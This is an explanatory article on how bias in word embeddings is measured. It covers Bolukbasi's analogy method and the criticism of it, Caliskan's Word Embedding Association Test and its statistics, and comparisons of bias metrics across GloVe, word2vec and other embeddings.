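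This follows from the formula. "Doctor" has a cosine of 1 with itself, so "nurse" can score higher only if it leans enough towards "woman", where a word's lean is its cosine with "woman" minus its cosine with "man". If the cosine between "nurse" and "doctor" were 0.6, the lean of "nurse" would have to exceed that of "doctor" by more than 0.4. With "doctor" excluded, the main alternative might be "physician". If its cosine with "doctor" were 0.75, the lean of "nurse" would have to exceed that of "physician" by only a little more than 0.15.

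### Earlier criticism of the analogy test

Others had noticed the problem before Nissim and colleagues connected it to bias. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, tested skip-gram vectors trained on web pages and Wikipedia. When he allowed words from the question as answers, the answer to questions such as "debug is to debugging as scream is to" was the third given word ("scream" here) in 93% of cases and the second ("debugging") in another 5%.

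Linzen also tried leaving out the analogy. For plurals, returning the nearest neighbour of the third word gave the right answer 70% of the time. Moving in the opposite direction from the one the analogy calls for still gave the right answer 45% of the time. A correct answer may therefore show only that two words are close together, not that the embedding represents the relation between them as a consistent direction.

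Schluter (2018) found the same weakness in GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia and newswire in *The word analogy testing caveat*. Accuracy on Mikolov's test fell from 71.9% to 19.4% for the 300-dimensional vectors when she allowed words from the question as answers. She suggested that the vectors for the words in a pair are often so close together that subtracting one from the other leaves almost nothing.

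Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, found that the differences between paired words in the Google News vectors are about as long as the word vectors themselves, which rules out Schluter's explanation for these vectors. Their explanation is that the differences are not parallel enough from one related pair to another. Adding one pair's difference to a word from another pair leads away from that word, but not close enough to the right answer.

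This leaves open whether the embeddings encode such relations at all. *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (Rogers, Drozd and Li, 2017) argues against vector arithmetic both as a benchmark and as a model of how embeddings represent relations. Fournier and colleagues agree that the standard test should be dropped, but they found regularities with a better one. They checked whether the differences between true pairs, such as France–Paris and China–Beijing, are more parallel than those between mismatched pairs, such as France–Beijing. On their scale, 0.5 means no distinction between true and mismatched pairs, and 1 means a perfect one. The Google News vectors scored 0.85 for grammatical inflections but only 0.56 for facts about the world such as capitals, and GloVe scored 0.86 and 0.62.

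The low scores for factual relations are a reason to read Bolukbasi's pairs cautiously too. Even mismatched countries and capitals have fairly parallel differences, because countries cluster in one region of the space and capitals in another. Similarly, "nurse" and "surgeon" can form a high-scoring pair because one lies on the female side and the other on the male side, even if the embedding doesn't treat "nurse" as the female counterpart of "surgeon".

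### The 50,000-word cutoff

Nissim and colleagues note that Bolukbasi and colleagues gave no reason for keeping only the 50,000 most frequent entries. The cutoff excluded "gynecologist", which is number 51,839, and "computer programmer", which is number 57,255.

The analogy in the title of Bolukbasi's paper therefore can't have come from the generator with its published settings. Nissim and colleagues confirm that 3CosAdd produced it. When they removed the cutoff and used the generator's formula to find a partner for "computer programmer", they got "schoolteacher" instead of "homemaker".

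The cutoff and the distance limit also affect which word the formula pairs with "doctor". Nissim and colleagues varied both for "man is to doctor as woman is to":

| Entries searched | Distance limit 0.8 | Distance limit 1.0 | Distance limit 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | doctors | nurse | woman |
| 50,000 | doctors | midwife | woman |
| 100,000 | gynecologist | gynecologist | gynecologist |
| 500,000 | gynecologist | gynecologist | nurse midwife |

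With Bolukbasi's settings, the answer is "midwife". A slightly stricter distance limit gives "doctors", which is not a stereotype, and a larger vocabulary gives "gynecologist". There is no list of correct answers to guide the choice of settings, so a single result from this formula is also weak evidence.

### Choosing the question and the answer

People who look for bias usually ask "man is to doctor as woman is to what?" and rarely ask "woman is to doctor as man is to what?" They can also look down the list of answers until they find an offensive one. Nissim and colleagues illustrate the danger of such selective searching with a 2019 paper by Manzini and colleagues on racial and religious bias, whose title contains the analogy "Black is to criminal as Caucasian is to police".

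Manzini and colleagues accidentally entered the question the wrong way round. They had found the analogy "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police", the opposite of the stereotype they reported. Nissim and colleagues confirmed the mistake with them.

Later versions of the paper corrected the error, but some of the new examples, such as "christian is to familial as muslim is to warzone", were no more convincing. When Nissim and colleagues tried to reproduce that analogy with 3CosAdd on the same vectors, "warzone" ranked 7,172nd on average. A researcher who can choose from thousands of answers will find a shocking analogy in almost any embedding. Nissim and colleagues recommend reporting all the top answers instead of picking one.

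### How far the objection reaches

Single analogies from 3CosAdd lose most, but not all, of their value as evidence. The rule excludes "doctor" but not "physician", which Bolukbasi's debiased vectors return for the same question about "he" and "she". The original vectors rank "nurse" above "physician", which suggests that gender affects the result. Comparing the two words' projections onto the gender direction would show this more directly, without mixing in their similarity to "doctor".

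The objection affects the generator less. It can't pair a word with itself either, but it isn't given a word like "doctor" to match, so it can list pairs like "queen" and "king" instead. Its stereotypes also don't depend entirely on the restrictions. When Nissim and colleagues lifted them and used the generator's formula to complete "he is to doctor as she is to", the answer was still "nurse". The choice of settings remains a problem, so the crowd's 29 pairs are better evidence that the embedding contains recognisable stereotypes than of how many.

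The exclusion rule doesn't affect the projections of occupations on the she–he line or their correlation with the crowd's ratings. Computing a projection involves no search for a best answer, so there is nothing to exclude, and every occupation on the list gets a score whether or not it fits a stereotype.

"Embeddings do encode human biases", Nissim and colleagues write, but they worry that popular analogies have exaggerated some biases and perhaps hidden others. The evidence of bias they cite includes the association test by Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, which compares fixed lists of words and so doesn't need to search the vocabulary for an answer.

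## How does the Word Embedding Association Test work, and what did it find in GloVe?

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) compares two sets of words by how close each lies to two further sets. For instance, it can measure whether men's names are more strongly associated with career words, relative to family words, than women's names are. Caliskan and colleagues modelled it on the Implicit Association Test (IAT) and ran it ten times on the GloVe vectors. Eight of the ten runs were based on published IATs, and all eight found associations in the same direction as the human results. The sizes of the scores can't be compared with the human ones, because they depend on how much words vary rather than how much people vary.

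### How the Implicit Association Test works

Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition*, had students sort words on a computer with one key for the left hand and one for the right. With flowers and insects, the test had five steps:

1. Press left for the name of a flower and right for the name of an insect.
2. Press left for a pleasant word, such as "lucky", and right for an unpleasant one, such as "poison".
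3. Do both tasks in alternation, so that flowers share a key with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones.
4. Sort flowers and insects again with the keys swapped.
5. Do both tasks in alternation again, so that insects now share a key with pleasant words.

Someone who associates flowers with pleasant things will find the third step easy and respond slowly in the fifth. The score is the difference between average response times in these two steps. Half the students did the harder combination first. Psychologists call the measure implicit because nobody has to say how they feel about insects.

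The 32 students were on average 167 milliseconds slower when insects shared a key with pleasant words. To get an effect size, Greenwald and colleagues took the logarithm of the response times and divided the average difference by its standard deviation across students. The result was 1.35, and psychologists conventionally call 0.8 a large effect.

In another experiment, 26 White students sorted first names common among White or Black Americans. They were on average 179 milliseconds slower when the Black names shared a key with pleasant words. On one questionnaire, 19 of the 26 expressed no racial preference or a preference for Black people, but 18 of these 19 had IAT scores that favoured White names.

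Psychologists dispute what Implicit Association Test scores reveal about a person's attitudes. A single score is also unreliable. When the same people take the test twice, their scores correlate at only about 0.50, according to Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021) in *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*. They consider this good enough for comparing groups but not for judging an individual. Caliskan and colleagues used only group results.

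### From response times to cosines

An embedding has no response times, so Caliskan and colleagues use cosine similarity instead. They treat a high cosine as analogous to a fast response, and they present this as an assumption. They took each set of words from an earlier study of people, so they couldn't pick words to get the result they wanted.

WEAT needs four sets. $X$ and $Y$ contain the target words, such as flowers and insects, and $A$ and $B$ contain the attribute words, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. Each target word $w$ first gets an association score:

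$$s(w,A,B)=\underset{a\in A}{\text{mean}}\,\cos(w,a)-\underset{b\in B}{\text{mean}}\,\cos(w,b)$$

The score is positive if the word is closer on average to the words in $A$ and negative if it is closer to those in $B$. The test statistic, $T(X,Y)$, adds up the scores in each target set and subtracts one total from the other. With $s(w,A,B)$ shortened to $s(w)$, it is

$$T(X,Y)=\sum_{x\in X}s(x)-\sum_{y\in Y}s(y)$$

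This total grows with the number of words, so Caliskan and colleagues also calculate an effect size. It is the difference between the two sets' mean scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores of all target words together:

$$d=\frac{\underset{x\in X}{\text{mean}}\,s(x,A,B)-\underset{y\in Y}{\text{mean}}\,s(y,A,B)}{\underset{w\in X\cup Y}{\text{std-dev}}\,s(w,A,B)}$$

Suppose $A$ contains male words and $B$ female words, and four occupations have these invented association scores:

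| Target set | Word | Association score |
|---|---|---|
| X | engineer | 0.30 |
| X | programmer | 0.20 |
| Y | nurse | −0.30 |
| Y | librarian | −0.20 |

The test statistic is 0.50 − (−0.50) = 1.0. The two means are 0.25 and −0.25, so they differ by 0.50. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.255, which gives an effect size of 0.50/0.255, or about 1.96.

The effect size depends on how the standard deviation is calculated. Dividing the sum of squared deviations by the number of words, 4, gives the 0.255 used here. Caliskan's published code divides by one less, 3, according to the supplement to *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019). That raises the standard deviation to 0.294 and lowers the effect size to 1.70. The choice matters less with more words, changing the effect size by about 3% with eight words in each target set and by 1% with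 25.

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues mention in a footnote that the effect size can't exceed 2. The value of 1.96 is close to that limit because scores are similar within each set of words but far apart between the two sets.

### What the p-value means

To find out whether a difference could be due to chance, Caliskan and colleagues use a permutation test. They pool the target words, divide them at random into two new sets of equal size, $X_i$ and $Y_i$, and calculate the statistic again. The p-value is the share of such divisions that give a larger statistic than the original sets:

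$$p=\Pr_i\left[T(X_i,Y_i)>T(X,Y)\right]$$

They describe the test as using "a random permutation of the attribute words", but this formula reshuffles the target words and keeps the attribute words fixed. Later software follows the formula. An R package that repeats the analysis also keeps the attribute words fixed, according to its manual, R-universe's *Tools and replication materials for Caliskan, Bryson, and Narayanan (2017)* (2024).

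There are only six ways to divide the four occupations into two pairs:

| Words in the first set | Test statistic |
|---|---|
| engineer, programmer | 1.0 |
| engineer, librarian | 0.2 |
| engineer, nurse | 0 |
| programmer, librarian | 0 |
| programmer, nurse | −0.2 |
| nurse, librarian | −1.0 |

No division gives more than 1.0, so the formula gives a p-value of 0. But chance isn't ruled out, because a random division would produce the original sets one time in six. May and colleagues avoid this problem by also counting divisions whose result equals the original. The p-value is then 1/6, or about 0.17, and no set of scores for four words could make it smaller.

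Caliskan's code instead draws 100,000 random divisions, fits a normal distribution (a bell curve) to their statistics, and calculates the p-value from that curve. For the four occupations, this gives about 0.045, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Whether the same four scores count as significant therefore depends on the version of the test.

Larger sets make the p-value easier to interpret. Two sets of eight words allow 12,870 divisions, and two sets of 25 allow about 126 trillion. But with the bell curve, the p-value contains no information beyond the effect size and the number of words. If each target set has $n$ words and the standard deviation is calculated as in Caliskan's code, the original statistic lies

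$$z=d\sqrt{n/2}$$

standard deviations above the average of the random divisions. This formula reproduces all ten of the p-values that Caliskan and colleagues report for GloVe, within rounding. For example, their tests of flowers and of names from a hiring study both have an effect size of 1.50. The p-value is below 10⁻⁷ for the flowers and only below 10⁻⁴ for the names, simply because there are 25 flowers and 16 names per set.

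A small p-value shows that the gap between these particular target sets is unlikely to come from a random division of their words. It doesn't show that other attribute words would give the same result, since the test never changes them. The R package can also resample all four sets in a separate calculation to give a range of plausible values, but the original analysis didn't include this.

### The ten tests on GloVe

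Caliskan and colleagues chose IATs that dealt with attitudes in society at large and that used lists of words instead of pictures. In the table, the first target set goes with the first attribute set. The researchers rounded the p-values up, mostly to the next power of ten.

| Target sets | Attribute sets | Words per target set, attribute set | GloVe effect size | GloVe p | IAT effect size | IAT p | People in IAT |
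|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| flowers, insects | pleasant, unpleasant | 25, 25 | 1.50 | 10⁻⁷ | 1.35 | 10⁻⁸ | 32 |
| musical instruments, weapons | pleasant, unpleasant | 25, 25 | 1.53 | 10⁻⁷ | 1.66 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 32 |
| European American names, African American names | pleasant, unpleasant | 32, 25 | 1.41 | 10⁻⁸ | 1.17 | 10⁻⁵ | 26 |
| the same, with names from a résumé study | pleasant, unpleasant | 16, 25 | 1.50 | 10⁻⁴ | none | none | none |
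| the same résumé names | pleasant, unpleasant (shorter lists) | 16, 8 | 1.28 | 10⁻³ | none | none | none |
| male names, female names | career, family | 8, 8 | 1.81 | 10⁻³ | 0.72 | < 10⁻² | about 39,000 |
| mathematics, arts | male words, female words | 8, 8 | 1.06 | 0.018 | 0.82 | < 10⁻² | about 28,000 |
| science, arts | male words, female words | 8, 8 | 1.24 | 10⁻² | 1.47 | 10⁻²⁴ | 91 |
| mental disease, physical disease | temporary, permanent | 6, 7 | 1.38 | 10⁻² | 1.01 | 10⁻³ | 135 |
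| young people's names, old people's names | pleasant, unpleasant | 8, 8 | 1.21 | 10⁻² | 1.42 | < 10⁻² | about 43,000 |

All ten differences have the expected direction. If the direction of each result were a coin toss, the eight tests with a human counterpart would have a 1 in 256 chance of all matching the human results. R-universe's *Replication* page reproduces all ten effect sizes to within 0.01 on the same vectors.

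The first two tests checked the method on harmless associations. Their scores of 1.50 and 1.53 show that WEAT can recover these associations using only the words that occur near each name.

The third test repeats the experiment with African American and European American names. The original lists had 50 names for each group. Caliskan and colleagues dropped 18 African American names that were too rare in GloVe's training text, and 18 European American names at random. The remaining European American names were closer to the pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.41.

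The next two tests use names from an experiment by the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan. They answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés that were identical except for the names, and found that applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to be offered an interview than those with African American names. In GloVe, the European American names were also closer to the pleasant words than the African American names.

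Caliskan and colleagues see this as further evidence that implicit bias helps to explain the employers' behaviour. The support is indirect, because WEAT uses no data about employers and treats closeness to pleasant words as a stand-in for an invitation to interview. Their use of two word lists strengthens the evidence. The longer unpleasant list includes "jail" and "poverty", which could be close to African American names because of what people write about crime and hardship. The shorter list has neither word and consists mostly of plain expressions of dislike, such as "horrible" and "nasty", yet the effect size is still 1.28.

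The test of mental and physical disease is less convincing. The words for mental disease are all adjectives for moods, such as "gloomy" and "tearful", while those for physical disease are mostly nouns, such as "influenza" and "virus". The list for "permanent" includes "chronic", which often comes before "disease" or "illness". The score could partly reflect grammar and common phrases rather than a belief about how long mental illness lasts.

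### The three gender tests

The human results for careers and for mathematics come from a public website where visitors completed over 600,000 tasks between October 1998 and April 2000, described by Nosek, Banaji and Greenwald (2002), in *Harvesting Implicit Group Attitudes and Beliefs From a Demonstration Web Site*. The online tests used far fewer words than the laboratory ones. The career test has eight in each set:

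- Men's names (first target set): John, Paul, Mike, Kevin, Steve, Greg, Jeff, Bill
- Women's names (second target set): Amy, Joan, Lisa, Sarah, Diana, Kate, Ann, Donna
- Words for working life (first attribute set): executive, management, professional, corporation, salary, office, business, career
- Words for family life (second attribute set): home, parents, children, family, cousins, marriage, wedding, relatives

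The effect size of 1.81 is the largest of the ten. With eight words per set and the standard deviation from Caliskan's code, the highest possible value is about 1.94, so the scores of the men's and women's names can hardly overlap. None of the names refers to a job or a family role, which makes this good evidence of a stereotype. However, famous people may have strengthened the associations for a few names. Web pages about a Diana often concern a royal wedding, and those about a Bill may well concern the founder of Microsoft.

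The other two tests reverse the arrangement, with school subjects as the target words and gendered words as the attributes. The mathematics test compares "algebra", "equations" and six similar words with "poetry", "dance" and six others, and its attribute words include "man", "he", "woman" and "she". The science test uses mostly family words for gender, such as "uncle" and "grandmother". Its targets include "NASA" and two famous men, "Einstein" for science and "Shakespeare" for the arts. The tests match the human experiment only approximately, because its participants sorted words for mathematics and science against words for arts and language.

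Both effect sizes are large by the usual convention, at 1.06 and 1.24, but the underlying differences in cosine are small. The *Replication* page gives the test statistics, and dividing them by the number of words per target set gives the average gap:

| Test | Test statistic | Gap between mean association scores | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| career and family | 1.267 | 0.158 | 1.81 |
| mathematics and arts | 0.199 | 0.025 | 1.06 |
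| science and arts | 0.346 | 0.043 | 1.24 |
| flowers and insects | 2.238 | 0.090 | 1.50 |

The gap for careers is more than six times the gap for mathematics, but the effect size is only 1.7 times as large. The effect size measures how consistently the two sets of words differ, not how strongly any word leans towards one gender. The 16 words for mathematics and arts differ so little in their association with gender that a gap of 0.025 separates the two sets fairly well.

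The mathematics and arts test also has the highest p-value of the ten, 0.018. All ten p-values remain below 0.05 under the Holm–Bonferroni method, which May and colleagues use to account for running many tests at once.

Each result is relative, so a positive score for mathematics could mean that the mathematical words lean male, that the artistic words lean female, or both. The score could also be positive if all 16 words leaned female, as long as the artistic ones leaned further. Telling these cases apart requires the association scores of the individual words, which Caliskan and colleagues don't report for these tests.

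### Why the human and GloVe effect sizes can't be compared

Caliskan and colleagues warn against comparing WEAT effect sizes with those from the IAT, because the "subjects" in their tests are words, not people. The IAT effect size is the average result divided by the variation between people, while WEAT divides by the variation between words. The table's career scores, 1.81 for GloVe and 0.72 for people, therefore don't show that GloVe is more than twice as biased as people.

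Caliskan et al. describe the embedding as roughly measuring the average association among everyone who wrote the training text. It does not record how much these writers differed, so nothing in it corresponds to the divisor used in an IAT. The writers are also not a representative sample of any population.

Across the eight tests with both human and GloVe effect sizes, the rank correlation between the two is about zero (−0.02). The careers and family test has the smallest effect of the eight in people and the largest in GloVe. Eight tests are too few to establish that the sizes are unrelated, but they provide no evidence that a higher WEAT score means a stronger bias in people.

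WEAT scores don't fit the conventional labels for small and large effects either. The usual effect size for two groups divides the difference between their means by the variation within the groups, and it has no upper limit. WEAT divides by the variation over all target words, which grows with the gap between the two sets. On the usual scale, mathematics and arts would score about 1.2 and careers and family about 5, so WEAT's limit of 2 makes the two results look much closer than they are.

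Human effect sizes also vary with how the experiment is run. In the experiment with flowers and instruments, the average slowdown was 223 milliseconds for students who did the easier combination first and 129 milliseconds for those who did the harder one first. The value of 1.17 for race in the table appears to be an average of two results, 1.30 for men's names and 1.03 for women's names.

### The same tests on word2vec

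Caliskan and colleagues repeated all ten tests on the Google News vectors. The 2016 draft describes every result as significant, but the published paper reports one exception, the test comparing the pleasantness of young and old people's names (effect size −0.08, p = 0.57). The paper attributes this result to the small number of names and their low frequency in the news text, which is much shorter than the text used to train GloVe.

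The result for race was also weaker. With the names from the original IAT, the effect size fell from 1.41 to 0.58 but remained significant. Rare names may explain this too, but so may differences between news articles and web pages in what they report about people. The comparison can't separate the two causes because the embeddings differ in both text and training method.

The gender results hardly changed. The effect size was 1.89 for careers and family and 0.97 for mathematics and arts. For science and arts it was 1.24, the same as in GloVe. These tests use common words and common first names, so both embeddings had plenty of text to learn from.

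## Did the two methods agree on the same embeddings, and why?

Occupations that lean female in the Google News vectors mostly lean female in GloVe too, by either method. Both groups checked this in 2016 and found correlations above 0.8. Neither group correlated its own scores with the other group's, but on a single embedding the two methods use nearly the same calculation to score a word, so their scores for individual words can hardly differ much. DirectBias and WEAT combine these word scores differently, however, so they can give different answers about which of two embeddings is more biased.

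### The reported correlations

Bolukbasi and colleagues projected occupation words onto the line between "she" and "he" in both embeddings and compared the two sets of projections. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues made the same comparison with their own score, which measures how much more strongly an occupation word is associated with eight female words than with eight male ones. Their August 2016 draft gives this result next to Bolukbasi's.

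| | Bolukbasi and colleagues | Caliskan-Islam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Score for each word | projection on the she–he line | association with 16 gendered words |
| Occupation words | number not given | 50 |
| word2vec vectors | Google News | Google News |
| GloVe vectors | "web-crawl", release not named | Common Crawl, 840 billion tokens |
| Spearman correlation | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Pearson correlation | not given | 0.88 |

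The Pearson correlation, unlike Spearman's, measures how closely the points fit a straight line. If the scores followed a bell curve, a Spearman correlation of 0.81 would mean that the two embeddings agree on which of two randomly chosen occupations is more female about 81% of the time, and a correlation of 0.86 would mean they agree about 84% of the time.

The gap between 0.81 and 0.86 is too small to show that Caliskan's score is more stable. If the 50 occupations were a random sample, the margin of error around 0.86 would extend from roughly 0.76 to 0.92. The two studies also used different occupations, and a list with more strongly stereotyped jobs tends to produce a higher correlation.

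The two groups may not have used the same GloVe vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues cite the GloVe paper and describe the training text only as a web crawl. Stanford distributed two sets trained on Common Crawl, one on 42 billion tokens and one on 840 billion, and either fits that description. The choice probably matters little, since both sets were trained with the same method on the same kind of text.

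The number of occupations behind the 0.81 correlation is also unclear. The DirectBias score in the same paper covers 327 occupations, but these include phrases such as "interior designer", which have no entry in GloVe. The workshop paper contains an earlier version of the comparison, without a correlation coefficient. Bolukbasi and colleagues give the number of professions there as 215 in the text and 249 in the plot caption.

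Bolukbasi et al. removed job names that are gendered by definition, such as "waitress", from the workshop plot, but they don't mention doing so for the 0.81 correlation. If "waitress" and "businessman" stayed on the list, they would raise the correlation, because any decent embedding puts these words at opposite ends of the gender axis.

Caliskan's list, which comes from American labour statistics, avoids this problem. The closest it comes to a gendered job title is "salesperson". Caliskan-Islam and colleagues shortened longer titles to a single, more general word, so that "chemical engineer" became "engineer", and dropped those they couldn't shorten. Their 0.88 is therefore the better evidence that stereotypes, and not just definitions, carry over from one embedding to the other.

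The two teams seem to have reached their main findings separately. Joanna Bryson, one of Caliskan's co-authors, wrote in a July 2016 blog post that the team had been "somewhat scooped" and was already "sitting on a ton of results", but she didn't list those results (Bryson, 2016). The draft cites the 0.81, so the team may have added its own comparison of the two embeddings after seeing Bolukbasi's.

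### Why the two word scores nearly coincide

Caliskan's association score subtracts one average cosine from another. If every vector has length 1, each cosine is a dot product, and averaging the dot products of a word $w$ with several vectors gives the same result as taking one dot product with the average of those vectors. Writing $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ for the averages of the two attribute sets,

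$$s(w,A,B)=w\cdot\bar a-w\cdot\bar b=w\cdot(\bar a-\bar b)=\cos(w,\,\bar a-\bar b)\;\|\bar a-\bar b\|$$

*Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* contains this derivation, which shows that the association score implicitly uses a gender direction running from the average female word to the average male word. A word's score is its cosine with that direction, multiplied by a length that is the same for every word in the embedding.

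If $A$ contains only "he" and $B$ only "she", the hidden direction is exactly the one that Bolukbasi and colleagues used:

$$s(w,\{he\},\{she\})=p(w)\;\|he-she\|$$

In the two-dimensional projection example, "nurse" has an association score of −0.336, which is its projection (−0.28) multiplied by the distance between "he" and "she" (1.2).

Multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change the order of the words or any correlation. If Bolukbasi and colleagues had used association scores based on "he" and "she" instead of projections, they would have found the same correlation of 0.81. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*, also note that the two definitions of bias match in this simple case.

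Longer word lists weaken the link only slightly, partly because the lists overlap. For occupations, Caliskan uses the female words "female", "woman", "girl", "sister", "she", "her", "hers" and "daughter", and the male words "male", "man", "boy", "brother", "he", "him", "his" and "son". Twelve of these 16 words, all but "sister", "brother", "hers" and "him", also appear in Bolukbasi's ten base pairs.

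### An average against a principal component

With several pairs, Bolukbasi's direction $g$ is a principal component, while the association score uses a plain average. Both are built from the same material. Suppose the gendered words come in $n$ pairs with differences $d_1$ to $d_n$. Then

$$\bar a-\bar b=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}d_i\qquad\text{and}\qquad g=\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i\cdot g)\,d_i$$

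where $\lambda$ is a positive number that gives $g$ a length of 1. The second equation is a general property of principal components. The average counts every pair equally, whereas $g$ weights each pair by how far it already points along $g$. If all pairs overlap with $g$ to the same degree, the weights are equal and the two directions are identical.

If three word pairs have the differences (1, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), their average points 18 degrees away from the first axis and their principal component points 22.5 degrees away, because the principal component gives more weight to the longer third difference. Scores based on directions only four degrees apart would be almost the same.

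The directions can differ more when the pairs have little in common. In the BERT example from *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings*, two of the 25 gender pairs dominated the component, while a plain average would have given them only 8% of the weight. This does not affect the correlation of 0.81, because Bolukbasi and colleagues computed it using only "she" and "he".

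Caliskan-Islam and colleagues also adjusted their scores in a way that the projection doesn't. To compare individual words with statistics, they divide the association score by the standard deviation of the word's cosines with all the gendered words:

$$\frac{s(w,A,B)}{\underset{x\in A\cup B}{\text{std-dev}}\,\cos(w,x)}$$

The 0.88 probably refers to this adjusted score, because that is the score they define for occupations. The division never changes which gender a word leans towards, but it can change how the words rank. A word that is slightly but consistently closer to all the female words can rank above one that leans more strongly but less evenly.

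The adjusted score would be useless with a single pair, because every word would score 2 or −2, however weak its lean. In the two-dimensional example, the cosines of "nurse" with "he" and "she" have a standard deviation of 0.168, and dividing −0.336 by that gives −2.

### Why Caliskan used lists instead of a direction

Word lists even out the effect of words with several meanings, but so do Bolukbasi's ten pairs. Caliskan's group also wanted a method that covers more than gender. They argue that embeddings absorb "the entire spectrum of human biases reflected in language", not only biases that someone can list in advance. Lists are more flexible than pairs because their words don't have to be matched. "She" is the obvious counterpart of "he", but no particular insect is the counterpart of "tulip", and no particular African American first name is the counterpart of "Brad". The association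 score still uses a direction, from the average of one list to the average of the other.

### Where DirectBias and WEAT can disagree

The two methods can agree on the gender bias of individual words and still disagree on the embedding as a whole. DirectBias averages the size of each word's bias, without its sign, over one set of words, while WEAT keeps the signs and compares two sets.

This example uses invented scores for four occupations in two embeddings. To keep the arithmetic simple, both methods here use the same gender direction, with a length of 1, so they give each word the same score. A positive score means the word leans male.

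| | Embedding P | Embedding Q |
|---|---|---|
| engineer | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| programmer | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| nurse | 0.22 | −0.08 |
| librarian | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| DirectBias | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| WEAT test statistic | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| WEAT effect size | 1.94 | 1.99 |

P is almost three times as biased as Q by DirectBias, but Q is more than twice as biased as P by the WEAT statistic, and their WEAT effect sizes are nearly equal. All four jobs lean male in P. DirectBias measures the full lean of each job, while WEAT measures only how much further the first two lean than the other two.

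Schröder and colleagues borrow two terms from a 2021 study by de Vassimon Manela and colleagues. A "skew" is a tendency of all the words to lean the same way on average, and a "stereotype" is a difference between groups of words. WEAT is designed to measure stereotypes. DirectBias responds to both, and its score doesn't distinguish between them.

In WEAT's test of careers and family, the first names are the target words and the career and family words are the attributes, so the hidden direction runs from family to career. This looks like a different measurement from a projection on gender, but the test statistic $T(X,Y)$ doesn't depend on which words play which role. For target sets of $n$ words each, with averages $\bar x$ and $\bar y$,

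$$T(X,Y)=n\,(\bar x-\bar y)\cdot(\bar a-\bar b)$$

Men's names lie 0.158 further towards the career words than women's names do, and by this formula the career words also lie 0.158 further towards the men's names than the family words do. The effect size can differ between these two comparisons because it divides by the variation among the target words, which are the names in the first comparison and the career and family words in the second.

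### What happened when one direction was removed

A 2026 experiment by Kresin and colleagues seems at first to contradict the algebra. They removed the first principal component of a set of gender pairs from GloVe, word2vec and fastText, a related kind of embedding. The average projection of neutral words on the gender direction fell to nearly zero in all three. The WEAT score fell more slowly and less regularly as they removed further components, sometimes rising again. Removing any single component on its own made little difference to the WEAT score.

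Part of the contrast follows from how the two metrics are defined. If the gender direction is the first component, removing that component sets every projection on it to zero, whatever the vectors contain. WEAT depends on the difference between the attribute averages, and any part of that difference outside the removed component remains.

How much of the WEAT score remains after the component is removed depends on the attribute words. If these were the same gendered words that defined the component, most of the score should have disappeared, provided that the average and the component point in roughly the same direction. More could remain with other words, such as first names. Kresin and colleagues don't list their WEAT words, so their result can't show how much the two metrics differ when they use the same gendered words.

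### Rankings of whole embeddings

To compare DirectBias and WEAT properly, a study would have to score many embeddings with both and check whether the rankings match. Badilla, Bravo-Marquez and Pérez (2020) came closest with *WEFE*, a framework for running different bias metrics on the same embeddings and word lists. They ranked seven embeddings by four scores, but did not include DirectBias.

Two of the four are WEAT's test statistic and effect size. Relative Norm Distance (RND), from *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, compares a word's straight-line distances from the average vectors of two groups. Relative Negative Sentiment Bias (RNSB) trains a classifier to separate two attribute sets, such as positive and negative words, then measures how unevenly the classifier scores words for different groups.

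Badilla and colleagues averaged each score over several word tests for gender. In the resulting ranking, 1 is the least biased embedding:

| Embedding | WEAT statistic | WEAT effect size | RND | RNSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec Google News, hard-debiased | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| ConceptNet Numberbatch | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| GloVe, Twitter | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| GloVe, Wikipedia and newswire | 4 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
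| fastText, Wikipedia and news | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| LexVec, Common Crawl | 6 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| word2vec Google News | 7 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

Even the two versions of WEAT rank GloVe and word2vec differently. The original Google News word2vec vectors are the most biased of the seven embeddings by the test statistic, at 0.90, compared with 0.66 for GloVe trained on Wikipedia and newswire. But GloVe is the most biased by the effect size, at 0.84, compared with 0.82 for the Google News vectors. Which embedding is more biased can therefore depend on whether one divides by the standard deviation, though this GloVe release is not the one Caliskan and colleagues used.

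Badilla and colleagues conclude that the metrics are consistent with each other for gender. The Spearman correlations between the columns of the table give this some support, but they depend heavily on two embeddings that rank near the top on every metric. One is the version of the Google News vectors from which Bolukbasi and colleagues had removed gender bias. The other is ConceptNet Numberbatch, which adds information from a database of facts about words.

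| Scores compared | All seven embeddings | Without those two |
|---|---|---|
| WEAT statistic and WEAT effect size | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| WEAT statistic and RND | 0.61 | −0.10 |
| WEAT statistic and RNSB | 0.43 | −0.10 |
| WEAT effect size and RND | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| WEAT effect size and RNSB | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| RND and RNSB | 0.89 | 1.00 |

With seven embeddings, a correlation must reach about 0.79 to be unlikely to arise by chance. Only two of the six correlations do, and one of those is between two versions of WEAT. Among the five remaining embeddings, RND and RNSB give identical rankings, while the WEAT statistic's ranking is unrelated to theirs. Five embeddings are too few for firm conclusions, but the metrics seem to agree mainly on the easy cases.

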